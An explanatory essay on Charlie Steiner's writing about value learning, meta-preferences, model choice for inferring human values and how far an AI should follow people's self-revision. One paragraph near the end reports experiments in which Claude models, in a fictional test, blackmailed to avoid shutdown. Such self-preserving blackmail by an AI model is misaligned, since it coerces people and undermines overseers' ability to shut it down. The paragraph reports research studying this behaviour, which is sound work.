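# Charlie Steiner on meta-preferences and naturalized ethics in value learning

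## Value learning and the problem of locating human values

In value learning, an AI system infers what humans value from evidence about them and acts on the result. The approach is appealing because nobody has written down human values completely enough for a powerful machine to follow. Daniel Dewey proposed an early version in 2011, according to *Value Learning* (2024), an encyclopedia entry on the web forum LessWrong. Dewey's agent would assign a probability to each of a pool of candidate utility functions (rules that score outcomes by how good they are) and revise those probabilities with experience.

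Charlie Steiner has a PhD in condensed matter physics and writes independently about value learning, mostly on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. He argues that human values exist only as parts of models of humans, so an AI cannot find them until something determines which model to use.

Steiner came to this view after giving up an earlier one. In July 2018 he was asking whether a few labelled examples could teach an AI right from wrong. In February 2019 he published *How to get value learning and reference wrong*, which explains why his drafts on that approach had failed. He made most of the argument later that year, in *Humans aren't agents* in March, *Training human models is an unsolved problem* in May, *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* by July, and *The AI is the model* in October. He gave a talk on meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences)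 in June 2020 and published an essay on naturalized ethics a month later. In August 2021 he began a sequence on Goodhart's law, the observation that optimizing a proxy for what one wants makes the two diverge.

### What an AI would have to learn

The object level consists of ordinary preferences about the world, such as wanting a strawberry, a cigarette, or a friend's good health. An AI that granted these preferences as people stated them would often fail those people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the case of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred box A respects his decision but does not get him the diamond.

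Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, built a general proposal on such cases, called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Under CEV, an AI would do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. Yudkowsky adds rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation: "spread" is how unpredictable it is, "muddle" is how much it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. When spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing.

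All this assumes a rule for getting from Fred's brain to his volition. Yudkowsky grants that no display on the back of Fred's neck shows his volition and that somebody must define the rule. He also grants that the word "volition" guarantees nothing, since someone could apply it to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

Machine learning researchers have a more compact target. *What is ambitious value learning?* (Rohin Shah, 2018) describes the aim as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what humans care about. An AI could then use this function to pursue those things more capably than humans do. Steiner began with much the same hope. In *The AI is the model*, he recalls expecting to extract something like a utility function, separate from any planning or reasoning, and plug it into an AI that would turn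 preferences into choices.

### Values as parts of a model

His argument against that hope starts with the brain. In *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* he writes that "preferences aren't really written in Fortran on the inside of our skulls" (Fortran is an old programming language). An engineer with a perfect brain scan would find neurons and connections, but no list of values to copy out.

Steiner holds that the word "value" names part of a description. People predict and discuss one another in terms of beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance, and a desire is one part of that kind of description. In *Humans aren't agents* he illustrates this with a thermostat that has one temperature sensor and turns on a furnace when the reading falls below a set point. One can usefully say that it wants the house at that temperature. But if the vents to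 the upper floor are blocked, the thermostat doesn't try to clear them, and it now behaves as if it wanted only the downstairs warm. An observer can revise the description to cover blocked vents, then other disturbances, but each revision makes it more mechanical, until it is about input voltages and the word "wants" adds nothing. Nobody supposes that one of these descriptions reveals what the thermostat really wanted.

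Steiner thinks that several models can fit the same person, each useful over some range of circumstances, and that these models assign the person different values. In the environment of his distant ancestors, he would act like someone who wants fresh fruit and vegetables. With Doritos on the shelf, he acts like someone who wants tasty food. On heroin, he would act like someone who wants more heroin, and anatomy and chemistry would predict that behavior better than his tastes would. An AI learning human values must therefore be told which model to use or learn which one to use, and Steiner suggests that it might have to learn from humans how they model humans.

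A commenter on the post objected that anyone who builds an AI wants something from it and is to that extent an agent, and that a model of humans detailed enough to predict that people will write essays about thermostats would have to include this. Steiner agreed that humans want things in the everyday sense, but denied that a unique, privileged function leads from a person's physical state to the things they want. The commenter largely accepted this, but insisted that some models of a person are better than others and that the brain must have some way of weighing them, which research might uncover. That is a fair point, but it is compatible with Steiner's position. A weighing procedure found in the brain would be one more fact about how humans model themselves, and someone would still have to decide how much authority to give it.

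Shah offers another way to keep a definite target. In principle, one could rank every possible course of action, take the best, and treat any utility function that recommends it as the true one. When a reader replied that the ranking would consist of difficult judgement calls, Shah agreed that he was speaking normatively. His construction shows that such a function exists if the ranking does, but it gives an AI no way to find the ranking.

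### One smoker, several sets of values

Suppose a man smokes every day but tells anyone who asks that he wants to quit. He may value smoking, which he enjoys and chooses to do, and say he wants to quit because his family likes to hear it. Or he may sincerely value quitting but be addicted, so that craving overrides his choice. Both accounts predict that he will smoke and say he wants to quit, but they imply different things about what a helpful AI should do with his cigarettes.

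More observation may not settle which account is right. Suppose he accepts a pill that ends the craving. The addiction account predicts this, but the enjoyment account can also explain it if we add that he takes the pill, too, to keep the peace at home. Most people would find that explanation strained because of what they already believe about people, but an AI without those beliefs has no reason to agree.

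Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalized this difficulty. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner converts a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation, and accounts for all the person's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. The observer is assumed to know π in full already, so further observation can't help.

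Behaviour alone then places no limit on R. For any reward function whatever, one can define a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. The usual defence against such tricks is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given pair. It fails here. They construct three absurd pairs that are all compatible with π:

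- a planner that outputs π regardless, with a reward of zero for everything, so that the smoker wants nothing and acts by reflex;
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, so that he wants exactly what he does at every moment;
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the signs of those rewards reversed, so that he hates everything he does and unfailingly picks the worst.

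In any compatible pair, applying p to R yields π, and a few short operations then turn π into each absurd pair. So no sensible account of the smoker can be much shorter than the absurd pairs.

A second result is harder to dismiss. The reversed planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), so −p(−R) = p(R) = π. If we start with the account in which the smoker values quitting but is addicted, and reverse both the planner and every reward, we get a man with exactly opposite values who behaves identically. The two descriptions have almost the same length, so we cannot use simplicity to choose between them.

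These proofs make the mild assumption that operations such as "take the maximum" and "change the sign" are short in the programming language used. The further claim that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones remains a conjecture, and the reversal result does not depend on it. To support the conjecture, Armstrong and Mindermann note that a realistic account of human bias must contain a lot of detail, and that people's judgements of rationality vary between cultures and even with the order of questions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that it cannot get these from observation. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

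Later work tries to supply some of the missing information by hand. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) models what human evaluators believe about an AI's behaviour, so that the AI can interpret feedback based on false beliefs. It also characterizes when ambiguity about values remains.

The theorem supports only part of Steiner's position. It concerns inference from behaviour, so it does not rule out a person having one true reward function that their behaviour never reveals, and it does not cover evidence from the brain itself. For the stronger claim that there is no unique set of values to find, Steiner relies on the thermostat argument and on a reply in the discussion of *Humans aren't agents*. There he argues that dividing a brain into a part that wants and a part that makes mistakes is itself an abstraction, with choices left open.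 That reply is plausible, but it relies on there being no agreed way to make the division, and nobody has proved that neuroscience could not favour one.

### Why better prediction does not help

Steiner suspects that any model expressive enough to learn human values is also expressive enough to predict humans in some quite inhuman way. He once thought that with the right kind of human model, training for predictive accuracy would yield human values automatically. *Training human models is an unsolved problem* explains why he gave up this idea. A model that treats people as perfectly rational gives them clear values, but the wrong ones. If people buy lottery tickets and drive without seatbelts, the model implies that both are worth preserving into the far future. Allowing for laziness, bias and poor foresight makes the model more realistic, but each allowance weakens the link between what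 people do and what they value.

In *Some Comments*, Steiner discusses Armstrong's agenda, a scheme for combining people's many partial preferences into a utility function. He also argues that human values "only appear in a narrow zone of abstraction", above biology and below population statistics. Neither a description of a woman's cells nor a table of national gym attendance contains anything that counts as her wanting to go to the gym. With ample computing power, training that rewards only accurate prediction favours ever finer detail, because detail improves predictions. This pushes the AI's model below the level of abstraction where values appear.

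Adding a special "human" module to such a fine-grained model would not fix it. *The artificial intentional stance* (2019) illustrates this with a person who wants to eat a strawberry. The desire is about eating and strawberries as people think of them, so the AI needs human-level concepts for the whole scene, not just for the person.

Steiner doubts that limits on computing power would favor one particular way of modeling humans in terms of desires. A model that uses little computation has to be coarse, but it can still be useful. As a commenter on *Humans aren't agents* pointed out, someone far worse at chess than Garry Kasparov can predict that Kasparov will beat a random opponent, without predicting a single move. Steiner accepts that thinking in terms of desires may be efficient, but notes that the psychological models people use have changed over history.

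Choosing the most accurate hypothesis can also go wrong when humans supply labelled examples of what they want. Steiner noted in February 2019 that the hypothesis that best fits such examples is "the things the humans would give as examples", including their errors. If a plastic strawberry is realistic enough to fool the labellers, the best predictor of their labels classifies it as a strawberry.

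### The dispute over generalization

A commenter on *Some Comments* objected at length to the claim about levels. The commenter's own values included a healthy body and a large, happy population, which hardly seemed cut off from biology or statistics. An AI that could express those values in lower-level terms would be doing what we should hope for. If the worry was that the AI would extend human values wrongly to new cases, the commenter argued, then the problem was generalization, which is central to all machine learning. Advanced AI would need algorithms that generalize well anyway, so its builders would already have the solution. The commenter supported this by noting that people learn the values of foreigners despite differences between their brains.

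Steiner answered that the level of description matters because it determines what happens in new cases. Today, wanting to be healthy and wanting one's organs to match a detailed specification may lead to the same choices. Once technology allows people to become cyborgs, a person who wants to be healthy might welcome the change, while a person who wants those organs preserved would refuse. He also argued that generalization depends on more than the algorithm. Dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a neural network during training, helps image recognition because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, and engineers already know that the boundaries they want are usually smooth. Someone has to supply the corresponding knowledge about human values.

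He then separated three things that "generalize well" could mean for an AI with a large set of human answers to moral questions:

| Task | Steiner's illustration | What success gives |
|---|---|---|
| Predict further answers of the same kind | Sorting images or sentences into familiar categories | Answers like those in the training set |
| Predict answers in situations unlike the training set | Giving the binary form of 33 after seeing only 0 to 20 | The answers people would give to new questions |
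| Give better answers than the flawed examples | Learning to play Atari games at a superhuman level from human demonstrations | Something closer to what people meant |

Progress at predicting more answers of the same kind need not carry over to the other tasks. Giving better answers than the examples usually requires a model of the human who produced them that separates what the person was trying to do from how well they did it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour does not determine how to make that separation. Language models have become far better at predicting human answers since this exchange in 2019, largely as the commenter expected, but that improvement does not refute this part of Steiner's reply.

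The commenter proposed that the system list every reasonable way of extending the examples, construct cases on which those extensions disagree, and ask people about the cases until few candidates remain. This would probably settle many ordinary questions, including some about our smoker. Steiner had doubts about remote and unfamiliar cases, where people contradict themselves, answer to protect their self-image, or have not thought for long enough. The commenter replied that if no human judgement can be trusted there, nobody can be trusted to build the AI either. But people don't have to be right about everything for the procedure to work, as long as there is some way to tell which of their answers should count. People have opinions about that too. The smoker, for example, may ask the AI to disregard whatever he says while he is craving a cigarette.

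## What meta-preferences are and how to stop the regress

A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. It may concern which of them count, how an observer should infer them, or how they should change. Someone who spends every evening on random online videos may deny that this shows a "real" preference. A smoker may ask an AI to ignore what he says during a craving when it infers what he wants. Another person may wish to become more generous.

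Many meta-preferences depend on facts that the person doesn't yet know. *Conditional meta-preferences*, a short post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of wanting to adopt a philosophical position if someone offers a very convincing argument for it. Another person might want to keep believing something despite strong evidence against it, but drop the belief if most of their friends did. An AI would have to know how the person wants to respond to arguments and events they haven't yet encountered, so it could not record such attitudes as a list of approved and disapproved desires.

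### Three readings of one wish

In his talk of June 2020, Steiner describes three things that we might mean by saying that a smoker wants to quit:

- he would take a pill that stopped him from smoking, if someone offered it;
- he has certain emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit;
- if he were training a superhuman AI, he would try to change its code so that it did not treat smoking as one of his real preferences.

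These signs can conflict. A man might talk about quitting for years but refuse the pill every time, or never complain about smoking but take the pill at once. Someone who distrusts medicines might refuse the pill but still edit the code, because he doesn't want a powerful machine to supply him with cigarettes forever. An AI that looked for only one of these signs would misjudge some of these men.

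Steiner says that the three share a pattern but no essence. We speak of "wanting to quit" because the signs usually occur together, which makes the phrase useful despite the exceptions. He counts meta-preferences as a subset of preferences, so they too are part of a description of the person. If he is right, an AI cannot use meta-preferences as an independent check on its model of a person, because it needs a model to find them.

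After the talk, Ruben Bloom asked whether the smoker could instead be described as two sub-agents, one that likes smoking and one that does not. Steiner could imagine a parliament of sub-agents whose shares of the vote change over time, but he doubted he would end up thinking about it that way. Bloom expected the two descriptions to be equivalent. They might still lead an AI to different policies, because a parliament gives the sub-agent that likes smoking some votes, while a smoker who disowns the desire may want it to have none.

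### How the regress arises

If values exist only as parts of models of humans, an AI must choose a model before it can infer any values. Steiner (2020), in *Gricean communication and meta-preferences*, answers that it should choose the model that humans think is best. But what humans think is best is itself a preference, so it too exists only as part of a model, one that treats humans as having preferences about models. Several such models will fit, so the AI must choose again, and can again ask which one humans would think best.

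Suppose the AI uses a model M₁ to infer what people want, and a model M₂ to infer how they want the AI to choose M₁. It then needs M₃ to choose M₂, and in general Mₙ₊₁ to choose Mₙ.

The smoker example shows why the later steps matter. M₁ might model him as a man who enjoys smoking or as an addict. He asks the AI to treat him as an addict. The AI must now interpret this request, which may be his considered view of himself or something else he says to please his family. It could ask him how to interpret such requests, but it would have to interpret his answer too.

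In a forum discussion about inconsistent values, one commenter doubted that most people have preferences beyond about two levels. Another replied that one can keep asking people "why" and go back dozens of layers. They were partly counting different things, since the sceptic meant only articulated views that explain the preferences below them. The number of levels is finite on either count, but that does not settle which model to use, because a person's last opinion about themselves can be unreliable even if they have no further opinion about it.

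Steiner accepts that an infinite tower of preferences cannot fit into reality. He rejects the option of modelling people as having a finite number of levels of preferences and imitating those levels perfectly, because value learning would then aim to imitate humans perfectly. In the discussion of *Some Comments*, he wrote that he would consider it a failure to build an AI that does exactly what a human would do in its situation.

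### The headlight example

People already handle one kind of recursion well. The philosopher Paul Grice explained communication as action that depends on people's models of one another, and Steiner illustrates this with a driver who flashes his headlights to tell another driver to check hers. He isn't relying on a reflex. He expects her to work out why he did it. Steiner separates four layers:

1. He thinks that she should check her lights, so he flashes his.
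2. She knows that he is flashing because he thinks she should check her lights.
3. He knows that she will take the flash to mean that she should check them.
4. She knows that he is flashing because he expects her to read the flash as a signal about what he is thinking.

Someone who could reason only at layer 1 would have to treat other people as complicated, opaque stimulus-response machines. Each further layer adds stronger expectations about how the other person reasons. In principle the series could continue forever, but Steiner quotes Dennett's estimate that most people can keep track of no more than five or six orders, and drivers get by with fewer.

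The recursion stays manageable partly because the innermost model can be crude. Each new layer uses the results of the layers inside it and can ignore some of their details, so by layer 4 it may not matter that layer 1 oversimplified a driver. The models also get smaller as they nest, since one person's model of another contains a simpler model of the first person.

Steiner fears that meta-preferences nest outward. On the usual picture, the person who has preferences sits inside a larger "meta-preferrer" who has preferences about that person, the meta-preferrer sits inside a still larger one, and "the recursion explodes rather than converging". People cannot hold even one complete model of themselves in their heads. At best, he thinks, they hold general principles that are mostly consistent, do not fix any single preference exactly, and may change from day to day. A system that could ratify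 detailed models of human preferences about models would be so unlike a human that he would worry that something even less human was happening inside it.

Steiner later rejected the assumption behind this fear, that a meta-preference has to evaluate whole models. A preference for staying healthy concerns a small pattern in one part of the world, and a meta-preference can likewise concern a simple pattern found in some models of humans. "Ignore what I say during a craving" rules out many models of the smoker without requiring him to picture any of them in full. This removes much of the reason to expect an explosion, but it also means that many models will remain consistent with his meta-preferences.

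### Generators and patches

The generator approach treats each level of meta-preference as producing the level below. It avoids an infinite series because one mind computes all the levels, so a designer can look for a fixed point, a set of values that the mind endorses on reflection when judging by those same values. Steiner would prefer a fixed point that also judges easy cases roughly as humans do. He thinks one can make a very good case for this approach and sees hints of it in iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal in which a person answers questions with the help of many copies of an AI, developers train a stronger AI to imitate the combined result, and the cycle repeats.

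A small calculation shows what a fixed point involves. Its numbers, like those further on, are invented illustrations and not Steiner's. Let s be the weight, from 0 to 1, that an AI gives to the smoker's wish for a cigarette. Suppose that when the weight is s, the smoker would on reflection approve of the weight

f(s) = 0.2 + 0.5s.

He moves from 0.8 to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.45. At 0.4 the rule returns 0.4, so he approves of the weight as it stands. Each step halves the distance to 0.4, so he would end there even if he began at 0. The rule alone determines where he ends up. If the AI slightly misjudges how he reflects and uses 0.3 instead of 0.2, the fixed point moves to 0.6.

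The generator approach thus assumes that one model of an agent can answer the questions at every level, that its revisions reach a fixed point, and that this fixed point is recognizably human. Self-approval doesn't guarantee the third. For example, the rule f(s) = s² leaves both 0 and 1 unchanged, so a smoker who reflected by this rule could approve equally of ignoring his wish (0) and of granting it in full (1).

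Steiner raised a similar doubt in an exchange about one fixed-point design. He was not sure that the method gains much unless the starting point is already benign in a fairly strong sense. The researcher who proposed the design largely agreed that consistency is not enough, and wanted "consistency as a result of sufficiently humanlike deliberation". One safeguard is to give every question a limited budget for further questions, so that the system cannot settle on a strange answer that only endless consultation would support. The researcher also suggested using a fixed point for the system's built-in standards of rationality and having it learn everything else by gradual improvement. This is a good reply to the objection that fixed points must be inhuman, though it requires someone to know which deliberation is humanlike enough.

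Steiner prefers the patch approach, which starts from object-level preferences and treats higher levels as corrections that quickly become small. He compares it to perturbation theory, in which physicists solve a simple version of a problem and then add a series of corrections. Suppose the smoker's daily behaviour suggests a weight of 0.8 for his wish to smoke. His desire to quit subtracts 0.5. He also thinks people are too hard on themselves about bad habits, which adds back 0.1, but he suspects he thinks so mainly when he wants a cigarette, which subtracts 0.02. The running totals are 0.8, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.38. If each further correction is a fifth the size of the one before, with the opposite sign, the total settles at about 0.383, so an AI that stopped at 0.38 would be off by only about 0.003.

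If the corrections were −0.5, +1, −2 and +4, the totals would be 0.3, 1.3, −0.7 and 3.3. They would never settle, so the AI's answer would depend on where it stopped.

So the patch approach assumes that the object level is roughly right and that the corrections shrink. In physics, corrections often shrink because some quantity, such as the strength of a force, is small. Nobody has identified such a quantity for human values. Some high-level opinions also make large corrections. For example, a person who comes to believe that all desire is an illusion has revised every preference at once. Steiner speaks of finding an approximation scheme in which the corrections converge, but he has not shown that one exists.

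Steiner still has reasons for preferring patches. The levels can be different parts of a mixed model of human values, so no single model of an agent has to cover every question. A few layers, each simpler than the one below, also seem to him close to what he does when he thinks about metaethics. And he distrusts meta-reasoning that has too much power. Armstrong's agenda would sort people's partial preferences by level and combine them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. In *Some Comments*, Steiner objects that "humans often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", and that if he did not trust an AI, more steps of meta-reasoning would make him trust it even less. A mistake at the top of Armstrong's procedure affects everything below it, whereas the same mistake in a small patch does limited damage.

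### Asking a model for its concept of improvement

Steiner says he considered several patches that would not work before reaching the one he sketches. It borrows from semi-supervised learning, in which a system learns most of its structure from unlabelled data and needs only a few labels to connect that structure to human categories. In his sketch, a trained model has learned many features of the world because they help it predict its data. Someone "asks" it for what humans want, perhaps by giving it many examples, and this activates an internal representation. Asking for what humans would want under the idealized conditions of Yudkowsky's CEV then activates a different representation, and the patch is the change from the first to the second.

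In both cases the model matches a pattern, activating whichever feature best fits the request, and does not simulate anybody improving. Where people are slightly inconsistent, Steiner expects it to average their views, so that minor inconsistencies have only minor effects. Where they strongly disagree, the opposing views may cancel out. When asked about better people, the model shifts its picture of human values in a direction it associates with self-improvement. Steiner points out that humans do much the same. If you ask yourself what someone would do if they were a better person, you consult ideas you already have about moral growth rather than running through years of it.

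This means the patch takes little work, and it probably keeps the result familiar. For the smoker, it would probably produce someone like the man in a public health leaflet who has quit and is glad he did. But a stock idea of improvement can differ from what a particular man would conclude after thinking hard about his own life. Steiner grants that one might want to simulate the actual dynamics of self-reflection more explicitly, and he offers the sketch as a useful way to think about patches.

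He also admits that the sketch "runs straight into the alien concepts problem". The term goes back to Sotala's series *Concept Safety* (2015). An AI whose concepts differ from ours can agree with us on every familiar case and disagree on new ones, as in Steiner's example of health and cyborgs. Its concept of a better person might fit everything people have written about self-improvement, but differ from ours once technology allows people to edit their own desires.

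In *Some Comments*, written before the sketch, Steiner considered activating the right concepts in an AI through a text channel. He concluded that this would fail given very large resources, because predictive training favours finer detail than human concepts have, but he allowed that there might be a way to "cheat" in practice. The patch relies on there being such a way, and it seems more likely to work for models of moderate power than for the far stronger systems that worry him most.

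Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, gives a reason why more examples might not help. Some researchers hoped to teach an AI human concepts without teaching it human values, by training it on neutral questions such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal. Miles argues that when people meet strange enough situations, they revise their concepts in ways that depend on their values. Knowing people's present concepts accurately would then not be enough to predict how they would extend them. Steiner recognized this as the alien concepts problem. It is a particular problem for his patch, because the AI would need to know how people want to extend the idea of a better person, which is itself one of the meta-preferences the patch was supposed to supply.

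Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether described ideals carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on stories of AIs behaving well and on documents about its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why). In a fictional test where the model could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not focus on blackmail. Training on scenarios that resembled the test lowered misbehaviour on it but did not improve results on separate audits. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they were trained on first. But Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*,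 writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. None of this work tests Steiner's proposal, because it concerns ideals that a company wrote for an AI's own conduct, and the researchers did not use a model's concept of better people to correct its estimate of what actual people want.

Even an AI with the right concept of improvement would need a way to use it. In *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last post of his sequence on Goodhart's law, Steiner says that we don't yet know how to elicit higher-order preferences from models of humans, or how to translate them into changes to the value learning procedure. Engineers could give one component of an AI the job of avoiding large side effects, but he doubts that a single component could handle meta-preferences, because people can have preferences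 about how the whole AI operates. When a reader asked whether he had formalized the idea of modelling humans as they want others to model them, he said that he had not, and that any formula he could write would still contain parameters that stand in for hard problems, such as how to measure how closely a model resembles an agent.

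## How far an AI should follow people's meta-preferences

People who act on their meta-preferences also change them. In his June 2020 talk, Steiner gives the example of someone who develops empathy. They will have different preferences afterwards, and probably different views about how to change next. An AI that helps people change as they wish must therefore decide how far to follow their meta-preferences when each change can alter the meta-preferences that guide the next one.

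### Lakes and the ocean

Steiner compares self-revision to water running downhill. The water may collect in a nearby lake, which stands for a person who is still human, with some updated preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it may reach the Mississippi and flow out to the ocean, which stands for "some boring state that doesn't reflect much of my origin", where many different agents end up alike.

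The starting points that lead to the same end form a basin of attraction. A toy rule, again with invented numbers, makes this exact. Let s, between 0 and 1, now stand for the weight a man gives to strangers' interests over his own. Each time he reflects,

s becomes s + s(1 − s)(s − 0.5).

Above 0.5 the added term is positive, so caring about strangers makes him want to care more. A man who starts at 0.6 moves to 0.624, 0.653 and 0.688, passes 0.99 at the twelfth step and approaches 1. A man who starts at 0.4 moves to 0.376, 0.347 and 0.312 and approaches 0. A man at exactly 0.5 stays there, but any small change sends him further away, because near that point each step increases his distance from 0.5 by about a quarter. A man who starts at 0.51 therefore ends up close to 1, as does one who starts at 0.95, while a man who starts at 0.49 ends up close to 0.

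Both basins resemble Steiner's ocean, since each takes in half of all starting points and erases the differences between them. Creating lakes would require a different rule, such as one that moves a man halfway to the nearest tenth at every step. A man at 0.63 would then settle at 0.6, and a man at 0.92 would settle at 0.9. Each would end up slightly tidier but close to where he began.

The point where a person's preferences stop changing isn't necessarily a good one. At 1, the first man gives all the weight to strangers and none to himself, which he may not have wanted at the start. A commenter on the talk mentioned a theory that agents who follow their meta-preferences will, or at least might, become obsessed with a single goal.

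How much this should worry us depends partly on the shape of the basins. In the discussion of *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a commenter guessed that the basin around human values is broad if we are careful enough, though very thin along some dimensions and very thick along others. Being careful might mean building a system that works out values roughly as humans do and looks for mistakes using its current best idea of what a mistake is. If the guess is right, designers could recover from badly misjudging people in some respects, but not from a small error along a thin dimension. Nobody has shown which dimensions are thin. Steiner has since argued that self-reflection has many attractors for almost anyone, and that plenty of the stable outcomes are good.

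### When people change in jumps

Steiner was unsure about the metaphor when he presented it, because water moves continuously but people can change abruptly. He gave the example of reading a textbook, which might make someone more intelligent and change their meta-preferences in a relatively unrelated way, and the extreme case of suicide. In the toy rule, suppose the man at 0.6 reads a book that persuades him most charity backfires, and he drops to 0.45 overnight. He is now in the other basin, and later reflection takes him to 0. "Nearby" is then no longer a useful guide, because a person can land in a distant basin without passing through anything in between.

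Steiner considered smoothing the jumps by averaging over all the ways a person might alter themselves, but thought non-linear effects would make this fail. If the person is equally likely to jump to 0.9 or to 0.2, the average is 0.55, and the rule leads from there to 1, even though in half the cases the person would end at 0.

As a tentative fix, Steiner proposed describing people in a space with many more dimensions. Deep learning systems can represent faces by abstract features, so that one face changes smoothly into another and every point in between is still a recognizable face. A similar representation of people might turn what looks like a jump into a short, smooth path, and averaging might then work too. Steiner called this plausible but expected to keep finding problems with it.

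Ben Pace, who chaired the questions, liked the image and noticed that the face at the end belongs to a totally different person. This is also the image's weakness, because a path on which everyone is recognizably human can still lead somewhere the person at the start would hate. Pace added that trying to become more or less agreeable can have surprising effects on one's values. People sometimes notice in time to correct course, but he had no good theory of when they will.

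Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI risk, doubted that jumps weakened the picture much. He argued that one can admit them and still say that a certain large basin is probably bad. And if a person would reach that basin in a single jump, perhaps it is not so bad from their point of view, because in one sense it was close by. Steiner more or less agreed with the general point, but he objected to measuring distance by the number of jumps, because "distance is exactly the problem". He seems right. A first dose of heroin may be one step from an ordinary life, but few people would therefore call the addict's values close to their own. To say which steps are small, we need a view about which changes preserve what matters in a person, and people's meta-preferences are partly about that.

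Steiner also doubted the parliament of sub-agents because of jumps, since the sub-agents' shares of the vote would shift only gradually. In a later exchange he allowed that people sometimes act as if they contained several agents, such as when they reward themselves for doing chores or hide temptations from themselves. But he had in mind something like ten thousand overlapping models of a person, most of which do not bargain. Someone torn between saving five people and not killing one does not work out a deal in which each side gets its way part of the time.

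### Armstrong's alternative

Stuart Armstrong's agenda tries to limit drift by constructing a utility function from a person's preferences at one moment, or over a short period, instead of simulating years of reflection. It starts from "partial preferences", each of which compares two situations in a person's own mental model, such as being rich and being poor, while holding other things constant. To find more of these, an AI asks hypothetical questions, but only ones that leave the person in a fairly normal state of mind, because it could talk people into almost anything in a long enough conversation.

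The AI weights each preference by its intensity. It combines the meta-preferences first, then uses the result to raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about. Suppose a woman's wish to win arguments has a weight of 0.6 and her wish to keep her friends has a weight of 0.4. She would like to be less competitive, and by itself this meta-preference would halve the 0.6 to 0.3, which is less than the weight of her wish to keep her friends. But she made this resolution after a quarrel, and she thinks such resolutions deserve only half their apparent force. The AI applies that opinion first, so it cuts the 0.6 by a quarter instead of a half, to 0.45. Her wish to win arguments still outweighs her wish to keep her friends.

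Armstrong prefers a utility function because it tends to survive when an agent modifies itself. He expects people to modify themselves, and thinks it is safer to start with adequate, stable values than to let unstable ones change until they become stable. He concedes that this is hard on people who value continual moral growth. One could program a person's values to become less selfish on a schedule, but that feels like cheating to him, since everyone would know the final values in advance.

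Steiner objects that people's statements about meta-reasoning would often be disastrous if an AI carried them out. His objection is partly about where Armstrong's scheme gets its consistency. In *Some Comments*, he agrees that the scheme needs meta-reasoning, but he thinks this is only because it has no explicit model of the person to keep the answers consistent. Instead, it repeatedly relies on "amnesiac single-shot modules", which are people answering one question at a time. He says this would work very well if people were reliable about how to combine their own preferences.

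He gives no example of a disastrous statement, but Armstrong discusses a case that could serve as one. Many people would like a simple moral system. That wish is itself simple, so a procedure that favoured simple preferences would strengthen it, and it could then crowd out much of what those people care about. Armstrong guards against such loops by ordering the levels, so that a meta-preference can act only on preferences at lower levels, and by starting from a default method that people's views can modify only in specific ways. He also points out that higher-level preferences need not dominate. For example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour should not overrule a strong love for a particular person. Because the AI takes all of someone's preferences into account, a strong wish that nobody kill everyone should pull the result away from that outcome.

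These safeguards partly answer the objection, because they protect a person whose dangerous opinion is weak and whose ordinary attachments are strong. They do less for someone who holds the dangerous opinion with great conviction, and Armstrong admits that it is somewhat arbitrary how much weight a meta-preference needs before it seriously changes the method.

### Terrible meta-preferences

A commenter on an earlier version of the scheme raised this concern. He said he would worry less if the AI applied the scheme to someone like the philosopher William MacAskill, but many people have "seemingly terrible meta-preferences". Others merely have different ones, which would probably lead them to different values, and they can't all be right if some moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are such truths, he argued, people need some protection from their own bad ideas about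 how to reach moral conclusions, which the scheme doesn't provide.

Armstrong replied that in such cases he would give more weight to the preferences than to the meta-preferences. This is sensible for a kind man with a cruel ideology, whose everyday feelings are better than his principles, but it would harm a man who wants to be rid of his violent temper. Someone must therefore judge whether a person's preferences are better or worse than his meta-preferences. Armstrong accepts that designers will sometimes override a person's views about the procedure with their own, and that this may be inevitable because most people have never thought about how to combine preferences. He also accepts that an honest synthesis of an evil person's preferences will be evil.

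Even MacAskill is a difficult case, because he wants to find out what he values by doing philosophy, and an AI that respected this would have to learn to do philosophy too. Armstrong expected his system to produce a more modest result, one that MacAskill would find understandable but rather ad hoc. Armstrong aims for an adequate result because he doubts that there is an optimal one.

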